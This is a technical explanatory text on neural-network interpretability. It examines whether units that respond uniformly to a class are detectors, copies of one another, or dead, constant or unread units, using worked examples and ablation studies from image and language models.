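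In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) avoid the slow adjustment of gates by tracing contributions backwards. They start at the score of the predicted class and keep the smallest set of incoming connections whose products of weight and activation add up to at least half of that score. They repeat this for each unit those connections come from, layer by layer, back to the image. The path for a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images.

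In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the paths of two digits shared on average about half of their combined connections. The digit 1 had the most distinctive path, with an average overlap of around 0.35, while 5 and 8 overlapped the most, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues call these differences between paths "path specialization". The specialization is partial, since a large part of the network is used for several digits.

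### Paths that preserve the output without being critical

A small set of channels can give the same answer as the full network without being the set that the full network used. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed how this can happen in a ReLU network. Suppose a late unit adds the activation of one earlier unit and subtracts twice that of another. If both activations are 1, the sum is −1 and the late unit outputs zero. Switching off the second earlier unit raises the sum to 1 and makes the late unit active. A procedure that removes units while preserving the output can therefore keep units that contributed nothing to the original answer.

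Khakzar and colleagues designed a procedure that deliberately finds such units. At each step it removes the least important unit that is still active, and never an inactive one. They applied it to VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the kept units had been inactive for the same picture in the original network. They call these units "dead", meaning inactive for that picture, though the same units may be active for others.

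This procedure shows that such a result is possible, but not that it is common. The method of Wang and colleagues did much better in the same test. When all gates started at 1, as in the original work, about 8% of the selected units had been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the paths drifted much further from the originally active units. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the paths looked meaningful because of the starting value, which Wang and colleagues had not discussed.

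The objection applies mainly to the claim that a path is enough to produce the answer. It does not explain the losses that Wang and colleagues measured when they removed path channels from the full network. Setting a channel to zero changes nothing if it is already zero for that picture, so those losses must have come from active channels. When Bau and colleagues kept only 20 units in a layer, those units kept their original activations, because the removed units were in the same layer and did not feed into them. Units in later layers could still have become active for the first time, so the 77.7% for ski resorts is weaker evidence than the loss after removal.

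Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting units by how much they contribute to the network's original answer. A simple estimate of a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. An inactive unit contributes zero and is excluded automatically, so the absence of inactive units from the selected paths is not evidence that those paths are better. Khakzar and colleagues also used the selected units to find important parts of the input pictures, then removed those parts and retrained networks on what remained. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when they used Grad-CAM, an established method, to find the parts.

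A unit can also contribute heavily to a class score without being a detector for that class. In the invented network, unit 4 contributes the most to the cat score, although it does not distinguish cats from dogs. Under Qiu and colleagues' rule, it would be the only unit in the last hidden layer on a cat's path, because its 4 points exceed half the score of 2.5. Khakzar and colleagues' contribution estimate also ranks it first. A path for one class has to be compared with the paths for other classes before it can count as evidence of a class detector.

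### Transformers for pictures and sound

The experiments up to 2021 mostly used convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and repeatedly combine information from different patches. Each layer also contains a feed-forward part that processes the patches separately, and its hidden units are the usual candidates for detectors. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selected one such unit per layer for each picture, which in a 12-layer model is 12 units out of 36,864.

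The path is built one unit at a time, from the first layer to the last, by adding whichever unit gives the highest joint attribution score. The score is the sum of the selected units' original activations multiplied by the sum of their average gradients. These are gradients of the correct label's probability, averaged as the activations of all the selected units are scaled together from zero to their original values. The score averaged 1.0086 in the largest model, so it is not itself a change in probability, which cannot exceed 1. The removal test is therefore better evidence than the score.

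The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each group of units was set to zero. The first three models learned from labelled pictures from the start. The fourth, MAE-B-16, first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Model | Most active unit in each layer | Highest joint attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −5.28 |
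| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −26.50 |

Removing the most active units made almost no difference in the first three models, so a strong response is a poor sign that a network needs a unit. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested paths found by an earlier method, and removing those caused smaller losses than removing their own in all four models. They did not report results for randomly chosen units in this test. They also used each picture's correct label to help choose its path, then tested the path on the same picture. This favours units that raise the probability of the correct class, so the gains of 2 to 7 points from doubling the activations are less surprising.

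In most layers of ViT-B-16, a few units appeared on the paths of a class's pictures far more often than others, and classes with similar meanings used similar units. To test these units, Wang, Liu and colleagues found the most frequent path units for each class on 40 pictures, then switched off other units for the remaining 10. Accuracy was 54.1% with only five units left on in each affected layer, and 53.2% when they chose the five by activation alone, so the attribution score brought little benefit here. The units left on also depended on the true class of each test picture, so the choice itself could reveal information about the answer.

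The 2026 audio study, *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, did include random sets. Its selection rule is also closer to the idea of a steady response. For each unit, the researchers calculated the share of recordings in each class that gave it an activation above zero. They kept units whose shares were concentrated in a few classes, then picked the ones that were active most often for a given class. A unit that passes is reliable in that it is usually active for its class, though the strength of its response may vary.

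In a test on acted emotional speech, they switched off 22 units that anger and happiness had in common. Accuracy fell on both emotions and changed only slightly on the others. Removing 22 random units had smaller effects, scattered over the classes. The detector view predicts this pattern. The music test mentioned earlier supports it less. The network had classified classical music and jazz perfectly before the removal, and the researchers report no loss for either genre, only the gains for other genres. The units clearly affected the output, but this does not make them essential for classical music or jazz.

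Random sets are also a fairly easy comparison, because many of their units will be inactive for the class in question, and setting those to zero changes nothing. A harder test would use units that are equally active for the class but not selective for it. The most active units in the vision transformers come closer to such a control.

Similar results exist for models that do more than classify. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined three models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, using material from 25 cultural groups. Removing the units that responded to one culture mainly lowered accuracy on questions about that culture, while removing random units made little difference. The models still answered in the required format, so the damage was not general.

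*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used a stricter control, in a transformer that solves number puzzles. The researchers took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit left, and replaced the activations of the units linked to one of the two cells with their averages. This lowered the score of the correct digit for that cell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, but raised the score for the other cell on the same board by 0.66. General damage to the network would have lowered both scores. But a cell with one possible digit is a far more exact category than "bedroom", and an image classifier may not have units that specific.

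## The view that they are redundant copies of one another

Several units in a layer may carry the same information, so the network needs some of them but no particular one. In the invented network, units 1 and 2 have identical activations, and each adds 2 points to a cat's score of 2.5. Removing one lowers the score to 0.5, and the label is still "cat". Removing both lowers it to −1.5, and the network labels every cat "dog".

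Exact copies can always be merged if the weights are allowed to change. Suppose unit j's activation is always γ times that of unit i, and the two have weights w_j and w_i into some later unit. Together they contribute

w_i x_i + w_j γ x_i = (w_i + γ w_j) x_i

so unit i can do the work of both if its weight becomes w_i + γ w_j. Removing unit j without this adjustment may have a very different result. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, therefore distinguish two properties, which a later version of the paper calls redundancy and prunability. A unit is redundant if its activation is a linear combination of the activations of other units in its layer. It is prunable if removing it, with all other weights left alone, does not significantly change the network's output.

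### Copies that a network cannot lose

Take a unit with an activation of 5 on cats and 1 on dogs, a weight θ = 2 into the cat score, and a bias of −4.5. Cats score 5.5 and dogs −2.5. Now replace the unit with two exact copies, A and B. Any two weights that add up to 2 leave the scores unchanged, so the weights can be

½[θ + b, θ − b]

for any constant b. The table shows the scores after one copy is set to zero.

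| b | Weights of A and B | Without A: cat, dog | Without B: cat, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, −3.5 | 0.5, −3.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | −4.5, −4.5 | 5.5, −2.5 |
| 18 | 10, −8 | −44.5, −12.5 | 45.5, 5.5 |

With equal weights, the network can lose either copy and still label everything correctly. With weights of 2 and 0, which Casper and colleagues write as [θ, 0], B can be pruned, but removing A makes the network miss every cat. With weights of 10 and −8, removing A makes it miss every cat, and removing B makes it miss every dog. The activations of A and B are identical in all three cases, with a correlation of exactly 1, so duplicated activity does not by itself make a unit dispensable.

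The replacement value matters here too. If a copy is held at its average of 3 instead of zero, the network with weights of 10 and −8 gets every label wrong without A. It gets every label right without B, although each score still moves by 16 points.

The construction proves that such copies are possible, but not that they are common. Weight decay discourages them because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the equal split of 1 and 1, 4 for weights of 2 and 0, and 164 for weights of 10 and −8. A network trained with weight decay would keep large weights that cancel out only if something else favoured them.

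### Redundancy and prunability in wider networks

Casper and colleagues wanted to know why networks with far more units than a task requires don't become less accurate. They trained AlexNet and ResNet networks at widths from a quarter of the standard to four times the standard. For Inception-v3, another image classifier, they had the resources to test the larger widths in only one layer. Accuracy on new pictures stayed the same or improved as width increased.

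To measure prunability, they set a random share of one layer's units to zero and recorded the share of test pictures whose label stayed the same. They repeated this with larger shares and took the area under the curve, averaged over layers. An area of 1 would mean that no removal changed any label. They used random sets because finding the best set to remove is computationally intractable, so the measure describes a layer's units on average and does not identify which ones can be pruned.

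To measure redundancy, they calculated the correlation between every pair of sampled units in a layer over the test pictures, then counted how many others each unit correlated with above 0.5 or below −0.5. This is a loose standard for a copy, since at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. They chose it to make trends visible even in networks where correlations grew very little.

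Pairwise correlations can also miss redundancy. If two uncorrelated units have activations a and b with equal variance, and a third has a + b, the third correlates with each of the others at only 0.71, even though any two of the three determine the other. The later version of the paper uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, then counts how many are needed to reconstruct the activations within a set tolerance. This method detects such combinations as well as copies.

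In convolutional layers, both measures treat each position of a feature map as a separate unit. Removing one position may have little effect because its neighbours in the same map respond similarly, so these results don't show that whole feature maps are redundant or can be pruned.

In a network with random weights, doubling the width should double the number of redundant units and the number of prunable units. Training therefore has an effect only if these numbers more than double. In most of the trained networks, at least one of them did, while the number of units that were not redundant, or not prunable, less than doubled.

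| Network | Prunability as width grows | Redundancy as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Rises | Rises |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Rises | Falls |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, Glorot initialisation | Rises | Rises very slightly |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, LeCun initialisation | Rises | Rises |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, He initialisation | Roughly flat | Rises strongly |

The three AlexNets differ only in initialisation, the rule for drawing the random starting weights. With He initialisation, wider networks had more strongly correlated units but were no better at withstanding the loss of a given share of their units. Trained networks too can therefore become more redundant without becoming easier to prune, although the experiment does not show whether large opposing weights were the cause.

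A wider network doesn't have to contain spare units. Casper and colleagues give an example in which each input is a list of zeros and ones. The first number, which is also the label, is 1 if the count of ones among the remaining N numbers is odd and 0 if it is even. A network can classify these inputs with one unit that outputs the first number, or with 2^N units, one for each possible pattern of the remaining numbers. With N = 3, the wider network has eight units, none of which is a copy of another or can be spared.

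A network can also develop redundant copies without learning anything useful. When Casper and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which a network can only memorise, wide networks still developed redundancy, prunability or both. In ResNet56, random labels produced more redundancy than correct labels did, but prunability stopped growing with width.

### How training produces copies

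When a layer has more units than the task needs, several of them may learn the same thing. For example, if a layer with 128 units is trained on only two classes, starting from very small weights as in the analysis by Min and colleagues, many of the units would become multiples of one another.

Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with one hidden layer and inputs of 10,000 random numbers. The smallest starting weights produced the most redundancy. With very large starting weights, neither redundancy nor prunability increased with width. Casper and colleagues suggest that such networks may behave like kernel machines, which fit the data using features fixed in advance. Units that barely change during training would stay about as different from one another as they were at the start. However, the agreement with Min and colleagues' theory is only suggestive, because the random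 inputs lacked the class structure that the theory assumes.

The AlexNets showed the opposite trend, with more correlated units under He initialisation, which uses twice the variance of LeCun initialisation. In networks with only ten inputs, the starting variance made little difference. Initialisation clearly affects how many copies develop, but smaller weights do not always produce more of them. The training method also had some effect, as plain SGD produced more redundancy than Adam or SGD with momentum in the networks with 10,000 inputs.

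Dropout should also favour copies, because it discourages reliance on any one unit. Suppose dropout switches off each unit half the time and doubles the activations that remain, which keeps the average the same. Two copies with activation u and weights w_A and w_B then make a contribution with variance

u² (w_A² + w_B²)

Under dropout, a single unit with a weight of 2 adds a variance of 4u² to the score, two copies with weights of 1 add 2u², and four copies with weights of 0.5 add u². This noise raises the average loss because the loss is a convex function of the scores, and training can reduce that loss by spreading the weight evenly over more copies. Two copies with weights of 10 and −8 would add 164u², so dropout, like weight decay, discourages copies that cancel each other.

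This agrees with the smaller class losses that Zhou and colleagues measured after training with dropout. But their experiment did not show whether the layer had more copies or only used its existing ones more evenly. In the AlexNets that Casper and colleagues studied, dropout changed how redundant and prunable the networks were, but not how these properties changed with width.

### Pairs and groups of units that can replace each other

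If two units are copies that can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than the two separate removals combined. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* used this idea to look for redundancy in its small digit classifier, which labelled 94.6% of test pictures correctly. Units 12 and 19, mentioned earlier, fit this pattern for the digit six.

Units 12 and 19 were not interchangeable in general. Removing unit 12 alone lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, with losses of more than 80 points on ones, fours, sevens and nines. Removing unit 19 alone lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on ones. At most, the units could replace each other for many of the sixes, though removing unit 12 alone still lowered accuracy on sixes by about 30 points.

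The study inferred redundancy from the damage caused by removing units together, and did not compare the units' activations. Units that are not copies can produce the same result. Suppose a network classifies an image as a six by a margin of 3, and two unrelated units each contribute 2 points to that margin. Removing either unit leaves a margin of 1, but removing both leaves −1 and changes the label. The result shows that the label can survive the loss of either unit, but not that the two units carry the same information.

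Removing a unit may also have little effect because the unit has learned very little. Four of the 20 units in the same layer had only a small effect when removed, 1.4 points for unit 6. Their incoming weights had hardly changed from their random starting values, and there is no sign that they were copies.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues grouped units whose activations were correlated. They set all the units of a group within one layer to zero and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. If correlated units are copies, removing the whole group should eliminate a feature, while removing a random group should leave some copies in place.

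The correlated groups were more damaging than the random ones unusually often, both in small networks for handwritten digits and in VGG-16 and ResNet18 on ImageNet. In VGG-16 they were also more damaging on average, but in most of the other networks the average correlated group did about as much damage as a random one, or less. The result therefore fits the redundancy view for only some groups. Groups based on the network's weights alone gave similar results, so correlated activity may not be why the correlated groups mattered.

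The damage was also not concentrated in particular classes. In most tests, the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit classes was smaller than for random groups of units. This is evidence against the idea that correlated units are usually copies of a detector for one class. But Hod and colleagues grouped units by squared correlation, which also groups together units that respond in opposite ways, and those are unlikely to be copies of the same detector.

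### Random subsets that do nearly as well as the whole layer

Redundancy may extend across a whole layer rather than being confined to pairs or groups of units. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) recorded the last hidden layer's activations in ImageNet-trained networks on other datasets. They trained a linear probe on a random subset of the layer's units and compared its accuracy with a probe trained on the whole layer. For ResNet50, a probe on a random 20% of the units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random subsets gave very similar results, which is why they call the redundancy "diffused".

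Their measure is the share of units that can be discarded at random. For a layer of n units, let T be the probe's accuracy with all of them and T_f its average accuracy with f random units. Then

DR = 1 − f*/n, where f* is the smallest f for which T_f / T ≥ δ

and δ is the required share of the full accuracy. In practice they tried a few values of f with five random picks each. The table gives DR for δ = 0.9.

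| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

For ResNet50, about 205 randomly chosen units are enough for CIFAR-10, but telling apart 102 kinds of flower takes about 1,640. How redundant a layer appears therefore depends heavily on the task.

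Redundancy also depends on how the network was trained. It was higher in a ResNet50 trained on adversarial images than in one trained with the standard loss, and higher in vision transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet. It was lower in narrower layers. In a ResNet50 with only eight units in its last hidden layer, the probe needed about 90% of them, or seven to eight units. Dropout, at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8, and a penalty on correlations between units both had almost no effect. Nanda and colleagues had expected both to increase redundancy, and they suggest that it may be inevitable in a wide enough layer.

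These results could occur even if no two units were copies. Once a random subset contained more than about 20% of the units, it did about as well as the same number of principal components. The layer's activations apparently vary in far fewer important directions than the layer has units, as in the example with a, b and a + b. A random subset can then capture most of that variation even if no unit closely matches another.

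The probes also learn new weights for every subset, so they measure whether the information is available, not whether the original network could do without the other units. In the earlier example with weights of 10 and −8, a new probe could classify every picture from either A or B alone, but the original network fails if either is removed.

A subset of units can also fail on an entire class and still have accuracy close to the full layer's. If a probe on the full layer gets 90% right in each of ten classes, a subset that gets 90% in nine classes and nothing in the tenth has an overall accuracy of 81%, which is 0.9 of the original and meets the standard in the table. Nanda and colleagues tracked the inequality between classes with the Gini coefficient, a measure from economics that is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy. It rose as they discarded units, because most of the loss was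 in a few classes. A unit may therefore be redundant for most classes and still matter for one.

### Copies in large models

Language models offer similar evidence. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that such models can keep 97% of their accuracy with only 10% of their units. But as Nanda and colleagues point out, that experiment selected useful units from all layers instead of picking units at random from one layer.

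A more direct test removes units from the original model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of units that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six units, each in a different layer, promotes words starting with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing these units changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

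To find out how the six work together, they tried every subset on 100 prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities for the next word stay the same. They counted a prediction as preserved if the divergence was at most 0.2 and as disrupted if it was at least 0.7.

| Units removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
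| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The units in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The units in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The unit in layer 14 was the most effective when only one was left, with a divergence of 0.68, but removing it from the full group made almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the units contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. They had already switched off nearly all other feed-forward units in the six layers, so the table does not show how much those units could have helped in the intact model. They also selected the group by its influence on predictions, not by matching activations, so the six units may be interchangeable without being copies.

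Other groups had no such backup. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Even a very large model may lack substitutes for some important units. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 72 billion parameters collapsed after losing just three of its neurons, which number 1.1 billion by the paper's count.

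In image models, judging redundancy by what units appear to detect can also mislead. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents each unit's concept as a list of numbers, matches each unit with the most similar other unit, and averages these similarities into a redundancy score. The paper notes that units with similar concepts may still have different functions. The stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish look alike to a person, but a network may need separate units for them to tell the two animals apart.

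## The view that they are dead, constant or unread by later layers

A unit can respond identically to every picture of a class and still play no part in recognising that class. It may be dead, with an output of zero for every picture, or constant, with the same non-zero output for every picture. It may also be unread, meaning that its activation varies with the class but later layers give it little or no weight. In the invented network, unit 3 is dead, unit 4 is constant and unit 5 is unread. On cat pictures alone, all three respond as uniformly as units 1 and 2, which the network does use.

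Recording a unit's output on other classes is enough to show that it is dead or constant, because the output doesn't change from class to class. An unread unit looks like a class detector in any recording, so identifying one requires checking the weights of later layers or removing the unit and testing the network.

### Dead units

A ReLU unit that is off for every training picture usually stays off. Let x be the list of numbers entering the unit, v its weights and c its bias. Its activation h is

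u = v · x + c, h = max(0, u)

Training adjusts v and c in proportion to the gradient of the loss L, which for one picture is

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂h) g x, ∂L/∂c = (∂L/∂h) g

where g is 1 if u is positive and 0 if u is negative. If u is negative for every training picture, g is always 0, so the loss cannot change v or c. The gradient for each outgoing weight is proportional to h, so it is zero as well.

A single training step that is too large can kill a unit. Take a unit with one input between 0 and 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of 0.2. Suppose ∂L/∂h is 2 for a picture with an input of 1. With a learning rate of 0.7, the weight and the bias both fall by 1.4, to −0.4 and −1.2. Now u is −1.2 or lower for every input, so the gradient is always zero.

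Some dead units recover. As earlier layers continue to learn, x changes, and u may become positive again. This can't happen in the first hidden layer, where x is the picture. Weight decay continues to act on a dead unit, but if it shrinks v and c by the same factor, u keeps its sign. If it shrinks only v, u drifts towards c, and the unit eventually switches back on if c is positive.

Researchers count dead units by running a large sample of inputs through the network and looking for units that never switch on. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this for OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their sample had more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) from sources such as Wikipedia, legal texts, medical abstracts and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the feed-forward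 units were dead. Larger models had more dead units than smaller ones, and nearly all the dead units were in the first half of the network.

A unit that never fires in a sample may still fire on other inputs. If it is active for a share p of all inputs, the chance that it stays off for n independent inputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. For 20 million tokens, this limit is about one token in 7 million. It is really somewhat higher, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. For the 200 validation pictures per class that Zhou and colleagues used, the limit is 1.5%, so a unit that is off for all 200 bedrooms could still be on for one bedroom in 67.

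Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dead units may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample. This is plausible because they also found 5,351 units in the largest model that responded almost exclusively to a small group of tokens, such as the different spellings of "weather". A unit like this would count as dead if its tokens were missing from the sample. Other units were active only for the first few tokens of a text.

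The 70% figure does not apply to more recent language models such as Llama and Qwen, whose feed-forward layers replace ReLU with the smooth function SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u)). SiLU is zero only when u is zero, so a count of units that always output exactly zero would find hardly any, and researchers have to choose a threshold below which a unit counts as inactive. Units with strongly negative inputs can also still learn, though slowly, because the slope of SiLU at u = −5 is about −0.03 rather than zero.

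A unit that is off for only one class is not dead, and the network may depend on its being off to recognize that class. Suppose the cat score is 1 − h, where h is 0 for cats and 4 for dogs. Cats then score 1 and dogs score −3. Setting h to zero doesn't affect cats, but it makes the network label every dog "cat". Holding h at its average of 2 gives every picture a score of −1, so the network misses every cat.

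### Constant units

A unit that always outputs the same value a adds w_i a to the score of class i for every image, as a bias would. Deleting the unit and adding w_i a to each bias b_i leaves every score unchanged.

Removing a constant unit without adjusting the biases can make the unit look like a class detector. Setting unit 4 of the invented network to zero lowers the cat score from 2.5 to −1.5 on cats and from −1.5 to −5.5 on dogs. The network then misclassifies every cat but still classifies every dog correctly. Holding unit 4 at its average of 4 leaves the scores unchanged, because the unit always outputs 4.

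Large language models contain similar constants. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the hidden state, a list of numbers that a transformer carries from layer to layer for each token. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short text were far larger than the rest. These "massive activations" always occurred in the same two units, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141 (about 6% of the mean), while the median size was 0.2.

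Sun, Chen and colleagues then set these activations to fixed values in the layer where they first appear. When they used zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they used the activations' average values, it was 68.94%. The larger LLaMA2-13B's accuracy similarly fell from 71.94% to 37.50% with zeros and was 71.92% with averages. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero caused no loss.

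The model therefore depends on these values being large but not on their variation, even though a standard deviation of 141 is 700 times the median activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the variation has so little effect. Before each block, the model divides a token's hidden state by the length of that state. The massive activations dominate the length and keep almost the same ratio to one another, so if they all grow by 6%, the result of the division is practically unchanged. At these tokens, later blocks therefore receive nearly constant values, which the paper compares to extra model parameters.

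These units are constant only at particular tokens and have ordinary, varying activations at others. The constant value also depends on a trigger, which Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced to a single input of an early feed-forward block in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, this input was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others. When they fed the block random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in that position, but not if it was in either of two other positions. They found such an input in all six models they examined. A value can therefore be constant across a sample because every example meets the same condition, such as having a first token.

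Only some models need the constant. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the replacement test on a wider range of models. The table gives some of the results as perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
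| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the units' outputs with their averages was harmless in all six models, even though Owen and colleagues had calculated the averages on a different collection of texts. Replacing the outputs with zeros made the first two models useless but barely affected the last three. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeros would damage.

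A model can also learn to work without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with explicit bias terms in its attention layers, the parts that combine information from different tokens. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. This supports their view that massive activations serve as biases, at least in a model as small as GPT-2.

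Image models have such constants too. Sun, Chen and colleagues studied a vision transformer from CLIP, a system that matches images with text. Setting its two largest activations to zero significantly lowered accuracy on ImageNet, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference. They also tested models with registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Earlier researchers had thought registers collected information about the whole image. When Sun, Chen and colleagues fixed every register value in every layer at its average, the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and the smallest model's fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%.

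Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report that massive activations also occur outside transformers, including in a ResNet18. In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest activations to zero lowered accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, while doing the same to four random ones left it at 71.72%. They tested no replacement value other than zero, so accuracy may have fallen because the network lost a constant value rather than information about the image.

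They also propose a purpose for the constant. Suppose a later ReLU unit's other inputs add up to between −1 and 1, depending on the picture. If a constant unit adds 5, the later unit is on for every picture, and small changes to a picture can't switch it off. Without the constant, it is on for some pictures and off for others. In line with this, when Fahradyan and colleagues set the vision transformer's four largest activations to zero, the share of its predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack fell from 39.84% to 21.88%.

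### Unread units

In the last hidden layer, a unit affects the label only through the differences between its outgoing weights. If its activation is z and its weights into the scores of classes i and k are w_i and w_k, its contribution to the gap between the two scores is

(w_i − w_k) z

The difference between a unit's weights into two class scores is small if both weights are small, but also if they are large and nearly equal. For example, a unit with an activation of 2 on cats and 0 on dogs, and a weight of 3 into both the cat score and the dog score, raises both scores by 6 on every cat picture, so it never changes the choice between them.

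A small outgoing weight doesn't prove that a unit is unread. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged, a symmetry Kutomanov describes. The unit's effect on the score is its outgoing weight multiplied by the change in its activation between classes. With an outgoing weight of 0.01, a unit that goes from 0 on dogs to 2 on cats shifts the score by only 0.02, but one that goes from 0 to 200 shifts it by 2.

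In earlier layers, the effects of strong connections can cancel out. Suppose a unit again has an activation of 2 on cats and 0 on dogs, and two later ReLU units each copy it exactly. If their weights into the cat score are 5 and −5, they add 10 and −10 on a cat picture, for a total of zero. Removing the early unit therefore changes neither the cat score nor the label, even though removing either later unit alone shifts the cat score by 10 points.

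Transformers cancel some of their own signals. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds the massive activations to the hidden state and the 62nd adds values of about the same size and opposite sign. Almost none of the massive activations reach the final layer, but removing them early is disastrous because the blocks in between use them. A unit can therefore be essential even if the last layer does not read it.

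Voita and colleagues found signs that OPT also removes information about its input. For over 80% of the units that respond to particular tokens, the output pushes the hidden state away from those tokens. The "weather" unit makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word and "weather" less likely. They inferred this from the weights, without removing any units. The finding suggests that a layer can reduce information present in an earlier one, though other units may already have used it.

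An unread unit also differs from the spare copies in the previous section because it cannot take over from another unit. When units 1 and 2 are both removed from the invented network, unit 5 still responds only to cats, but its response does not affect the score because its weight is zero.

### What recorded activity can separate

Before comparing the on-off patterns of ReLU units, Kutomanov sorts the units into three categories.

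| Category | Pattern on the sample | Treatment | Units of the invented network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | Always off | Excluded from further comparison | 3 |
| Always active | Always on | Excluded from further comparison | 4 |
| Identical | Same mixture of on and off | One unit represents the group | 1, 2 and 5 |

The sorting ignores outgoing weights, so it puts the unread unit 5 in the same group as the two units the network uses. Always-active units also aren't necessarily constant. As Kutomanov notes, an always-active ReLU unit is a linear function of its inputs on the sample, so its activation can vary widely. For example, a unit with an activation of 3 on cats and 1 on dogs is always active, and it could be the only one that separates the two classes. The excluded units therefore need a second check based on their activations.

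Kutomanov also estimates that sorting the units in a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 units requires about 2.05 million sample inputs. That is enough to estimate how often each unit is active to within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence for all units together. This guarantee is too loose to establish that a unit is dead, since a unit that was never on in the sample could still be active for up to 5% of inputs. The calculation used above for silent units, adjusted to cover all 2,048 units at 99% confidence, lowers that limit to about 6 inputs in a million.

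Kutomanov thinks a large share of dead units, above roughly 10% to 40%, may indicate a problem with training or an unrepresentative sample. Voita and colleagues, who found much higher shares, suggest instead that large models have enough units in early layers for some to respond only to very specific patterns, so many rarely or never fire.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compares units that are strongly active in general with units whose activity depends on the kind of input. The researchers measured the size of each feed-forward unit's output in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on 10,000 random texts and 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They then set 28 units to zero (25 according to their results table) and measured accuracy on six language benchmarks.

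| Units set to zero | Average of six benchmarks | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 66.9% | 36.3% |
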